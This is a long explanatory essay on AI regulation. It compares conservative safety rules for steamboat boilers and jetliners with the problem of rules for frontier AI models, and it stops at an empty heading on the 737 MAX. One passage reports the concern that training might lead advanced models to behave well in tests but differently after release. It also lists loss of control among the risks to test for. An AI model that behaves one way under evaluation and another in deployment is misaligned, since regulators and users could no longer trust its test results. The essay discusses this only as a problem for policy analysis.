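# Whether AI Lacks the Stable Design Parameters That Conservative Engineering Rules Require

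## The objection and the terms it uses

In safety engineering, a conservative rule is a fixed limit that a regulator sets well short of the point where it expects harm, when nobody can measure the risk precisely. Regulators of steam boilers, aircraft and nuclear reactors relied on such rules, and all three technologies grew safer under them. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have argued over whether governments can regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way. One objection is that they cannot, because boilers, aircraft and reactors had stable physics, stable designs and failures that engineers could list, while an AI model's abilities emerge from training in ways nobody specifies.

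### Conservative rules and measured risk

The simplest conservative rule limits a single quantity. If engineers expect a metal part to fail at a load F, for example, the rule allows a load of at most L = F / k, where k, the safety factor, is greater than one. To write this rule, a regulator needs a rough value for F and good reason to think that lower loads are safer. The regulator doesn't need to know how often parts fail at load L, because the gap between F and L allows for that uncertainty, as well as for flaws in the metal and errors in the estimate of F.

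A rule based on measured risk instead sets a tolerable probability of failure, and the manufacturer has to show that the product stays below it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, takes its model from aviation, where a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour of operation. That is one failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous operation, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by testing a single aircraft. The evidence has to come from the records of many similar machines, or from calculations based on the records of individual parts.

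*Bounding the Black Box* treats the lack of a threshold of this sort as the central gap in AI regulation. That gap concerns measured risk, but conservative rules are meant for cases where the risk has not been measured. To sustain the objection, one would have to show that regulators lack even the rougher knowledge they could use to set F and k for AI.

### How a model acquires its abilities

The models at issue are mostly large language models and their relatives. Each is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer starts with random weights, feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next word fragment. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model predicts well. Further training then rewards answers that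 people prefer or that solve a set task.

The developer chooses the size of the model, the data, the rewards and the amount of computing power, but nobody writes a procedure for translating Polish or for finding a flaw in a web server. If the finished model can do these things, it is because doing them, or something close to them, helped it predict text or earn reward. Overall performance rises fairly predictably with computing power, but developers cannot use this trend to predict which particular ability will appear at which size.

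For conventional aircraft software, the DO-178C standard requires engineers to be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), this tracing fails for a neural network because the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes a European report on neural networks in aviation, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

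Testing therefore serves different purposes in the two fields. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, lists what tests do for an aircraft: they help engineers develop the design, verify its function and robustness, show the regulator that it complies with the standards, and confirm that the finished aircraft matches the design. Most of these purposes require a design or a standard to check against. An AI developer tests partly to find out what its model can do, usually through capability evaluations, which test for a particular dangerous or useful ability. Evaluators might give a model a deliberately vulnerable computer network and record whether it breaks in. A break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is less informative, since another prompt or better tools might have drawn the ability out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government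 body that designs and runs such tests, has described them as "a new and rapidly evolving science".

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the objection has five steps:

1. A conservative rule limits some property of the product itself, such as the pressure in a boiler.
2. Such a limit protects people only if regulators can measure the property, if harm follows from it in a stable way, if experience carries over from one design to the next, and if engineers can list the ways in which the product fails.
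3. Boilers, aircraft and reactors met these requirements when regulators wrote their rules.
4. AI models do not meet them, because their abilities emerge from training and nobody specifies them.
5. Therefore regulators cannot write conservative rules for AI.

Premise 3 is a claim about history and premise 4 is a claim about the present state of a science, and either may be only partly true. If past regulators wrote rules that worked before they had the relevant knowledge, premise 3 is false and premise 2 becomes doubtful, since it says that knowledge is necessary. Premise 1 matters because a regulator who can put the limit on something other than the model can avoid the conclusion even if every other premise holds.

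### The four conditions

Premise 2 contains four conditions, a division that is this reference's own. The fullest published treatment of similar questions concerns medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approach requires to work, and whether the most advanced AI models meet those requirements. In this approach, which they call approval regulation, the regulator requires tests before release and uses the results to decide whether to allow it.

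A measurable parameter is a quantity that an inspector can read off the product before any harm occurs. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear metric for the risk that an AI system poses, which they attribute to the generality and complexity of such systems. Two years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control.

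The link between the parameter and harm also has to be stable, so that a given reading indicates the same danger next month as it does today. But people other than the developer can change a model after its release. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or build scaffolding around it, meaning software, tools and memory that change what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either step can alter the risk, so a reading from before release may not describe the system in use. They also note a concern that training could lead advanced models to behave well in tests but not after release.

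Transferable experience means that what engineers learn from one unit holds for the next. Drug regulators can pool the histories of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Similarly, the aviation industry refuses to depart far from designs with a long service record, the hours of real use from which engineers calculate a failure rate. The sociologist John Downer calls this design stability. Carpenter and Ezell find it unclear when a modified AI model counts as a new one, and so how much engineers can learn about one system from an incident with another.

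The last condition is that engineers can list the failure modes, the particular ways the system can go wrong. A standard tool for this is failure modes and effects analysis, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes as a methodical examination of a proposed design for foreseeable failures. The list need not be complete. Carpenter and Ezell concede that in theory an unlimited number of things could go wrong with a drug, but say that in practice regulators know where to look for most of the risk. They give the example of liver damage, since many drugs place heavy demands on the liver and researchers have studied the problem extensively.

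Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, which they call deep ambiguity, people cannot even list the events. A conservative rule is a reasonable answer to Knight's kind of ignorance because it works without probabilities. It is a much weaker answer to deep ambiguity, because a limit that guards against one failure may do nothing about another that nobody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators never tried a severe enough fall in house prices. They expect the same bias in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its flaws, because testers try the scenarios they can already imagine.

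Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval of AI models must fail, and they warn against reading their analysis as "an impossibility result". Part of their reason is historical. The US law of 1906 gave the federal government power to remove drugs from the market but no veto over therapeutic drugs beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. Some of the conditions that approval regulation needs developed over this period, since the law itself helped to define what counted as a new drug. If regulation can create the conditions it needs, their absence at the start proves little. But Carpenter and Ezell also caution against patience, because a society may not be able to recover and learn from the most severe risks if they arrive early.

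Their subject is also closer to measured risk than to conservative rules. Drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined harms, and AI's poor fit with these requirements is one of the two obstacles they rank highest, along with enforcement. A regulator who wanted only a wide safety margin would need smaller samples and less precise definitions of harm.

### Who argues what

No single author appears to have published the whole argument, and its five steps combine claims from several. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) come closest in *When Code Isn’t Law*. They write that deep learning systems, unlike past technologies, "cannot be directly analyzed, specified, or audited against regulations", and that their behaviour emerges unpredictably from training. These claims cover premise 4 and much of premise 3, but they reject the conclusion. They want to keep the kind of expert agency that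 succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, with licences, compulsory disclosure of training data and the capacity to intervene quickly, while research continues on AI designs that can be proved safe.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave an earlier version of premise 4 in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential paper in the first round of this debate. They used the term "unexpected capabilities problem" for the possibility that dangerous abilities arise without warning and go unnoticed during development and even after release. They too reached the opposite conclusion from the objectors, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and ways of enforcing compliance.

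Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has held both positions in turn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explains why binding rules seemed premature to him in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. He thought a law written then would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, a likely outcome was that unimportant items took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks were not on the list. The 95% figure is illustrative, but the account is first-hand, and it describes a failure of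 the fourth condition. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become definite, above all in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a leading system could do. He now wants governments to regulate such models the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

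Amodei says that people can now name some of the failures, but he does not claim that model abilities have become predictable. His plan sets no fixed limit with a margin, so it does not contain a conservative rule on the model in the strict sense. Officials would instead judge the risk that testers found, which makes the plan depend heavily on the tests. In the legislative framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The company also expects the list of four risks to need revision, which partly addresses Amodei's own worry about fixed lists.

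### The separate comparison with nuclear weapons

The objection concerns rules that keep a reactor from melting down. A separate, more familiar dispute is about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) criticised proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to keep material out of weapons programmes. They argued that bombs need special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose software and hard or impossible to contain. They also saw no hard evidence at the time of a catastrophic risk from AI. These arguments don't address reactor safety rules. The alternative they favoured was something like the FDA, a model whose fit Carpenter and Ezell questioned a year later.

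The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) and found four uses of the nuclear past: the early control of a new technology, security strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last bears on the objection, and Hatz describes that group of studies as quite optimistic. She also defends the analogy in general, because nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas even where the technologies differ. But she says that transferring a policy directly requires closer similarity than those other uses do, so her defence is of limited help in borrowing a conservative rule.

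People can also compare AI to weapons without taking a view about engineering. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", which leaves open whether anyone can write a safe operating limit for AI. Amodei uses aircraft as his model for the present, but thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like weaponizable nuclear material and call for stricter measures.

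### Four replies

Four replies to the objection apply the conservative limit to something other than the model's abilities. Regulators could limit training inputs, chiefly training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten). Developers or governments could limit who has access to the most capable models. Regulators could approve a learned system only for a stated operating domain, the conditions within which people may use it. Or they could regulate the developer through process assurance, which means approving a product by checking how the company developed it, because testing cannot show that the product is reliable.

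## Steamboat boiler rules, 1838 to 1871

The objection assumes that regulators understood boilers when they wrote rules for them. American steamboats are a good test of this because the steamboat act of 1838 was the first federal safety regulation, and economists have reconstructed how often boilers exploded before and after it. Steamboats were the main transport on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries until railways reached the region in the 1850s. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), a thesis on the early inspectors, cites a count of 2,221 deaths from steamboat explosions over roughly the three decades to 1848, 79% of them on these western rivers.

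### Disputed causes

In 1830 engineers and scientists had several rival explanations for boiler explosions. Some thought hot iron split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Others blamed electricity. Many practical men blamed low water. When the water sank below the flues, the tubes that carried hot gases through the boiler, the iron turned red-hot and lost strength. Some added that cold water hitting this iron flashed into steam so fast that the boiler burst.

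The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and applied scientists, began an inquiry that year. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about sixty people at Memphis, the Treasury Secretary offered the institute money for experiments, the first time the federal government had paid for private research. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the budget was about $1,500. A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built two small boilers, one of glass and one of iron, and fitted them with thermometers and gauges. When the team injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added, the opposite of what the flash theory predicted. To test western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, the team took boilers to a quarry and raised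 the pressure slowly until they exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes a summary by the historian John Burke, who adds that the experiments disproved the hydrogen theory. A second team measured how iron and copper weakened at high temperatures.

The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, before Congress passed any of its three acts, but few people who ran boilers read the results. The institute printed only 500 copies, apart from a serial version in its own journal. Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding changed in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report with a run of 10,000. The argument continued after that. HeatingHelp's online archive *Boiler Explosions* lists a magazine article from March 1872 refuting the electrical theory.

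### How much boilers varied

Eastern steamboats ran on calm rivers and used large low-pressure engines that worked at about 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi). Western boats faced strong currents in shallow water, so their builders used light high-pressure engines. These ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. Builders made boilers from copper, cast iron and wrought iron, with one or two flues.

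The objection is partly right about design, because western builders had settled on a standard engine by the end of the 1830s. Its boilers were typically cylinders of quarter-inch iron plate, 42 inches across, and a large boat carried as many as seven or eight. The iron varied much more than the boilers' shape. Bernhardt describes poor iron, cracks around the rivet holes and dealers who put false quality stamps on their plates. Some boiler walls were so thin that they visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed.

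### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed the 1838 act after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year and certify that they were safe. The act contained no conservative rule because it set no limits, and each inspector decided for himself what counted as safe. The boat's owner paid him $5 per inspection, his only income from the post. Langlois and colleagues describe these inspections as often perfunctory or fraudulent, and say that even a careful look at a boiler was almost useless without a pressure test. The act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

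The 1852 act set a maximum working pressure and required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water pumped to one and a half times its working pressure. Builders had to use iron plate stamped to show its quality. Each boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and a reliable supply of water to its boilers. Inspectors also began to license engineers and pilots, and owners no longer paid the inspectors.

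Langlois and colleagues give the maximum legal pressure as 110 psi, and Bernhardt gives it as 150. Bernhardt found that riverboats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, above either limit, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170. If the limit was 110 psi, a boiler at that limit passed its annual test at 165 psi, less than many crews used every day.

To see what the two acts achieved, Langlois and colleagues divided the explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled each year. Averaging their yearly rates over four periods gives these figures:

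| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 53.9 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer well before 1838, as craftsmen made many small improvements. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 act, but a large effect after 1852. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with the actual rate of 2.2. By 1860 the expected rate had fallen to 3.7, and the actual rate was again 2.2. They attribute most of the change after 1852 to the water-pressure test.

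The evidence that the 1852 act worked is good but not conclusive. Shortly before it passed, many boats adopted the "doctor" pump, which fed water to the boilers while the boat was stopped. Older pumps ran off the paddle-wheel shaft and stopped with it, and most explosions happened at or near landings. Wrought-iron boiler ends and glass water gauges spread at about the same time. Bernhardt also reports that Denault, one of the three economists, had concluded in his doctoral thesis a year earlier that nobody could show the inspection service had lowered the death rate.

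Congress wrote the rules in response to individual disasters, and chose a pressure limit and a test without knowing how often boilers failed at any given pressure. As late as 1949, the historian Louis Hunter complained that nobody could calculate the danger of steamboat travel because nobody knew how far passengers had travelled.

The Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, also promoted a device based on one theory of what caused explosions. Bache had concentrated on monitoring heat, and the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed a "safety guard" containing an alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot. The department had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers called it a nuisance, it apparently worked badly, and inspectors quietly abandoned it by the early 1860s. The simpler approach of using stronger boilers and qualified engineers lasted longer. In Bernhardt's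 account, shrewd observers such as the steamboat agent William Redfield had recommended this approach after they stopped looking for a single cause.

### The Sultana and the 1871 act

The 1852 rules did not prevent the deadliest steamboat explosion. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 died, about three-quarters as many as in all American steamboat explosions in the three decades to 1848. The boat was running on a badly repaired boiler, which violated the act, and carrying far more people than its builders had intended. Local officials enforced the rules unevenly, and some were corrupt. A pressure limit also depends on the boiler being sound, and a bad patch reduces the real safety margin without changing the certified limit.

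In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central Steamboat Inspection Service, which could write detailed rules, require the same qualifications of all inspectors and limit passengers on a boat. The figures from Langlois and colleagues end in 1860, so they cannot show how the 1871 act affected river travel. Boilers on land, which the steamboat acts did not cover, kept exploding, and an insurance company counted 365 explosions across the country in 1897. By 1888 the same company had inspected almost 800,000 boilers and found about 93,000 dangerous defects. *Steam*, a boiler manufacturer's handbook, used these figures to estimate that more than one boiler in nine was dangerous.

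### How a pressure limit works

The strength of a boiler wall depends on a few quantities that an inspector can measure. Steam pressure pushes the two halves of a cylinder apart, and the metal along the sides holds them together. If t is the thickness of the plate, S its tensile strength (the pull per square inch that tears it) and r the radius of the boiler, then the cylinder should burst at a pressure of t × S / r. Dividing by a safety factor k gives the allowed pressure:

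P = (t × S) / (r × k)

Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches and is made of plate 0.5 inch thick with a strength of 55,000 psi. It should burst near 917 psi. With a safety factor of 5, the allowed pressure is about 183 psi.

This calculation ignores the joints, where rivet holes weaken the plate. If a joint had 70% of the strength of solid plate, the boiler would burst near 642 psi, and the real safety factor would be 3.5. Later boiler codes, such as the one the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 1915, added a term for the joints.

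The same formula, with the same strength and no allowance for joints, gives a bursting pressure of about 655 psi for a typical western boiler 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch plate. Its safety factor would have been about 6 at 110 psi, 4.4 at 150 psi, and 3.3 if a crew ran it at 200 psi. Crews could therefore exceed the pressure limit by a good deal without bursting the boiler, but by much less if the iron was bad.

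Congress did not need a general theory of safety factors to pass such a limit. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that the earliest use of the term recorded in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from 1858, six years after the act.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Hansson, a philosopher of technology, gives five reasons why engineers use safety factors: loads may be higher than expected, materials may be worse than expected, the theory of how the part fails may be imperfect, there may be unknown ways of failing, and people make mistakes. Most of these occurred with steamboat boilers. For example, crews ran them at 200 psi, and dealers stamped bad iron as good.

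If Hansson is right, it is a mistake to require a list of failure modes, as the objection does. Two papers he co-wrote develop the idea. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles that safety engineers use and argues that the difference between measured risk and uncertainty helps explain them. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) compares safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of parts to estimate how likely an accident is. It concludes that engineers need both, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

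That works for Knight's kind of ignorance, but it may not work for deep ambiguity, where nobody can list the dangers. Hansson himself says engineers usually choose each safety factor to guard against one particular way of failing, such as a single overload or fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. Any protection against unknown failures is then a side effect.

Cracks in boiler joints illustrate this side effect. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, published a letter from a museum curator who called cracks along overlapping seams by far the most frightening cause of explosions. The simple formula treats the boiler wall as seamless, so it leaves out these cracks. But lower pressure also puts less stress on the seam, so a boiler working at a fifth of its bursting pressure can survive a longer crack than one working at half. The margin does not stop the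 crack from growing, so inspectors still have to find it.

If hydrogen had caused the explosions, as one theory held, it could have ignited at low pressure as well as at high pressure, and a safety factor of 5 on steam pressure would have done little. The pressure limit worked because the real failures, known and unknown, mostly became less likely as the pressure fell. A regulator therefore needs to know that lowering (or raising) some quantity makes the system safer, even if nobody can explain every accident. This is a weaker requirement than the four conditions, since it doesn't require a list of failures. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives two examples from outside engineering: drivers who stay three seconds behind the car in front, and toxicologists who divide a dose from mouse experiments by a safety factor before applying it to humans. In both cases people know which direction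 is safer, as they did with steam pressure. In AI, the usual candidate for such a quantity is training compute.

Even for steam, lower pressure was reliably safer only for a given boiler, not across different designs. In 1824, after the high-pressure boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into whether to outlaw such boilers. Yet a congressional report that Langlois and colleagues cite found that low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people up to then. A weak boiler at low pressure can be closer to bursting than a strong one at high pressure, which is why the formula includes thickness and radius.

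Lower pressure also did not always make a boat safer. A steamboat without enough power in a fast current could hit the shore or another vessel, and Bernhardt says many more passengers drowned in such accidents than died in boiler explosions. Engineers who disabled their safety valves often did so to keep that power in reserve.

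## How aviation regulators predict the safety of a new jetliner

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on how often an aircraft's systems may fail dangerously, which Congress did not do when it limited steam pressure in 1852. They approve a new jetliner before it has carried paying passengers, and their predictions have mostly been right. If engineers had the knowledge described in the objection for any of the older technologies, they had it for the jetliner.

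### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance to manufacturers of large passenger aircraft, ranks failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such failures should be so unlikely that none is expected during the working lives of all aircraft of that type, and the limit for them is 10^-9 per hour. For a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is on the order of 10^-7 per hour.

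Regulators derived the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure from accident records. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from European regulators, reports that airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that faults in their systems caused about 10% of these. That is 10^-7 accidents from system faults per hour, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, as a round guess, that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the risk equally among them to get 10^-9 each.

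The FAA did not add numerical targets to its system safety rules until 1982, when aircraft had become more complex. Before then it relied on simpler requirements, one of which still applies. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and the failure must not be catastrophic. Like a conservative rule, this requirement does not depend on an estimate of probability. In its guidance, the FAA also recommends safety factors to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", and it warns that a design can meet the numerical target and still not satisfy the agency.

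### What testing can show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system fails only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Ten copies running continuously would take 114,155 years on average to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that manufacturers can rarely test more than ten.

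A test without failures is limited evidence of reliability. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(-λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. Engineers who have seen no failures in T hours can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T. To show that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour, they would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

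Engineers could instead repair faults as they find them and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend held, the last fault engineers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear, depending on the program.

### Multiplying the failure rates of parts

Manufacturers get around the problem by fitting backups and calculating the probability that a part and its backups all fail. If a part has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, the probability that two such parts both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 10^-8, provided they fail independently. Engineers can check the figure for one part in a laboratory and calculate the figure for the pair. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes how redundancy both makes machines more reliable and lets engineers claim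 a reliability they could never observe in a test.

The FAA's guidance works through an example with seven combinations of failures, any of which would be catastrophic. In one combination, a part with a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour breaks during a flight of 2.5 hours, when a second part has already failed without anyone noticing. The second part fails at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour, and its failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The probability of both is:

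(10^-7 × 2.5) × (4 × 10^-6 × 1,000) = 10^-9 per flight

The probabilities of the seven combinations total about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per hour, which meets the target. The design still does not comply, because of a rule the FAA adopted in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule limits how far a manufacturer can rely on a part that may already have failed unnoticed. In the example, the hidden failure has a probability of four in a thousand, and the limit is one in a thousand.

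The multiplication is also valid only if the parts fail independently. In June 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean because the aircraft flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought it so unlikely for all four engines to fail that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup both shut down because their software produced a number too large for them to handle.

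The FAA tells manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure such as fire, bird strikes, and errors in design or maintenance. But engineers can look only for causes they think of, and nobody had thought of volcanic ash. Downer also points out that something has to detect a failure and bring in the backup, and if engineers duplicate that mechanism, they need another one to manage the duplicates.

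### Downer's explanation

Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that these difficulties should make it impossible to build machines as reliable as jetliners, or at least to know that they are that reliable. His article *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* gives a short version of the argument.

Tests and models always differ from real use in some way, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, they need tests and models that capture whatever might go wrong once in 10,000 hours. To show ten times that reliability, they also have to capture events ten times rarer, such as an odd combination of inputs or a material that corrodes under unusual conditions. With each tenfold increase, they are more likely to have overlooked something important. Downer argues that tests and models stop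 being good enough long before engineers can show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and that some accidents will result from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

He calls these rational accidents. In an earlier paper, *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010), he developed the idea from Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988. He disputed the usual assumption that such failures always result from avoidable mistakes.

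Downer accepts that jetliners' accident record implies critical systems that fail less than once in a billion hours, but he argues that calculations alone could not have achieved this. Manufacturers calculated and tested what they could, then spent decades investigating accidents and near misses to find problems their tests had not caught. Those lessons stayed useful because each new aircraft closely resembled the last. To preserve that similarity, the industry delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised large commercial advantages. On Downer's account, regulators predict a new jetliner's safety well largely because this design stability lets them use the service record of older aircraft as evidence.

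He therefore doubts similar claims for technologies without such a record, such as nuclear reactors. His explanation is hard to test because pilot training, weather radar and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The best evidence comes from aircraft with unusual designs.

### The Comet and Concorde

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and an Indian inquiry blamed the storm. Two more came apart over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. Investigators found that repeated pressurisation of the cabin had caused the January crash. Stress concentrated around the openings in the cabin, and cracks grew there with each flight until the metal tore. They thought the same process probably explained the April crash. The windows had rounded corners, although Harvard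 Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* gives the popular explanation that square windows were the cause.

De Havilland had tested for this kind of cracking. A section of cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, whereas the aircraft lost in January 1954 had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost in April about 900. The company's engineers had earlier tested the same section's strength by pumping it up to as much as twice its normal pressure. That stretched the metal slightly at the points of highest stress and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in ordinary Comets. Nobody realised until after the crashes that the strength test had made the cracking test unreliable.

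The Comet's cabin also had a safety factor of about 2.5 against bursting, more than the 2 that the rules required. That margin protected the cabin from a single overload of pressure but not from thousands of normal flights. This supports Hansson's remark that engineers usually choose a safety factor with one type of failure in mind.

Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound on a slender triangular wing, kept a perfect safety record for 24 years. In July 2000 one ran over a strip of titanium on a Paris runway. A tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the fire and crash killed 113 people. It was Concorde's only fatal accident, but the whole fleet made only about 90,000 flights, of which British Airways flew a little under 50,000. The rate is:

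1 / 90,000 = about 11 fatal accidents per million flights

The generation of Boeing 737s that entered service in the late 1990s has had fewer than 0.1 fatal losses of an aircraft per million flights, so Concorde's rate was more than a hundred times as high. Because Concorde's rate is based on a single accident, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 62 per million, but even the lower end is three times the 737's rate. Concorde's 90,000 flights before that accident were weak evidence of its safety, since they ruled out only fatal accident rates worse than about one in 30,000 flights.

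Concorde is a weaker example of a hidden flaw than the Comet, because the danger from its tyres was known. They had burst dozens of times before 2000, and at Washington in 1979 the fragments punctured fuel tanks. The airlines and regulators knew this and made some changes, but did not remove the danger. The case is more relevant to learning from accidents, because only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers, and manufacturers of ordinary jetliners had little reason to study their faults.

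### Special conditions and the Boeing 787

When an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are safety rules for that design. It handled new flight-control technology this way for years, while its general criteria for judging aircraft systems still dated from 1970. Committees of industry and government experts began work on revisions in the 1990s and recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and the FAA adopted new rules in 2024. A regulator can therefore approve a new technology before general rules for it exist, but it has to examine each design separately.

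Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, in service since 2011, used this route much more. Composites, mostly carbon fibre set in plastic resin, make up 50% of its structural weight, according to the trade magazine CompositesWorld, compared with 12% on the earlier Boeing 777. MIT Technology Review described it as the first airliner with composite wings and with fuselage sections made from a single piece of composite.

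Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, largely agree with Downer about the previous fifty years, when long-range airliners changed only incrementally and kept the tube-shaped body, swept wings and mostly aluminium structure. But their *Radical innovation in scaling up* (2016) treats the 787 Dreamliner as a radical innovation. If they are right, the industry abandoned an important part of its stable design without the losses that followed the Comet's introduction. Investigators have not traced any fatal 787 accident to its composite structure.

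One could reply on Downer's behalf that Boeing could draw on earlier experience with composites. CompositesWorld names a business jet and the B-2 bomber as forerunners, and airliners already used composites in smaller parts. But no jetliner had used them on this scale, so the 787 suggests that an industry can make a large change safely if it has first gathered experience elsewhere, though how much experience it needs is a matter of judgement.

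The safety prediction for the 787's batteries was less accurate. The batteries were lithium-ion, a type with almost no record in large airliners, and the FAA wrote special conditions for them. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two did so when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times the estimate. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing redesigned the battery installation. Nobody died, partly because one of the two aircraft was parked at the time.

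### The 737 MAX

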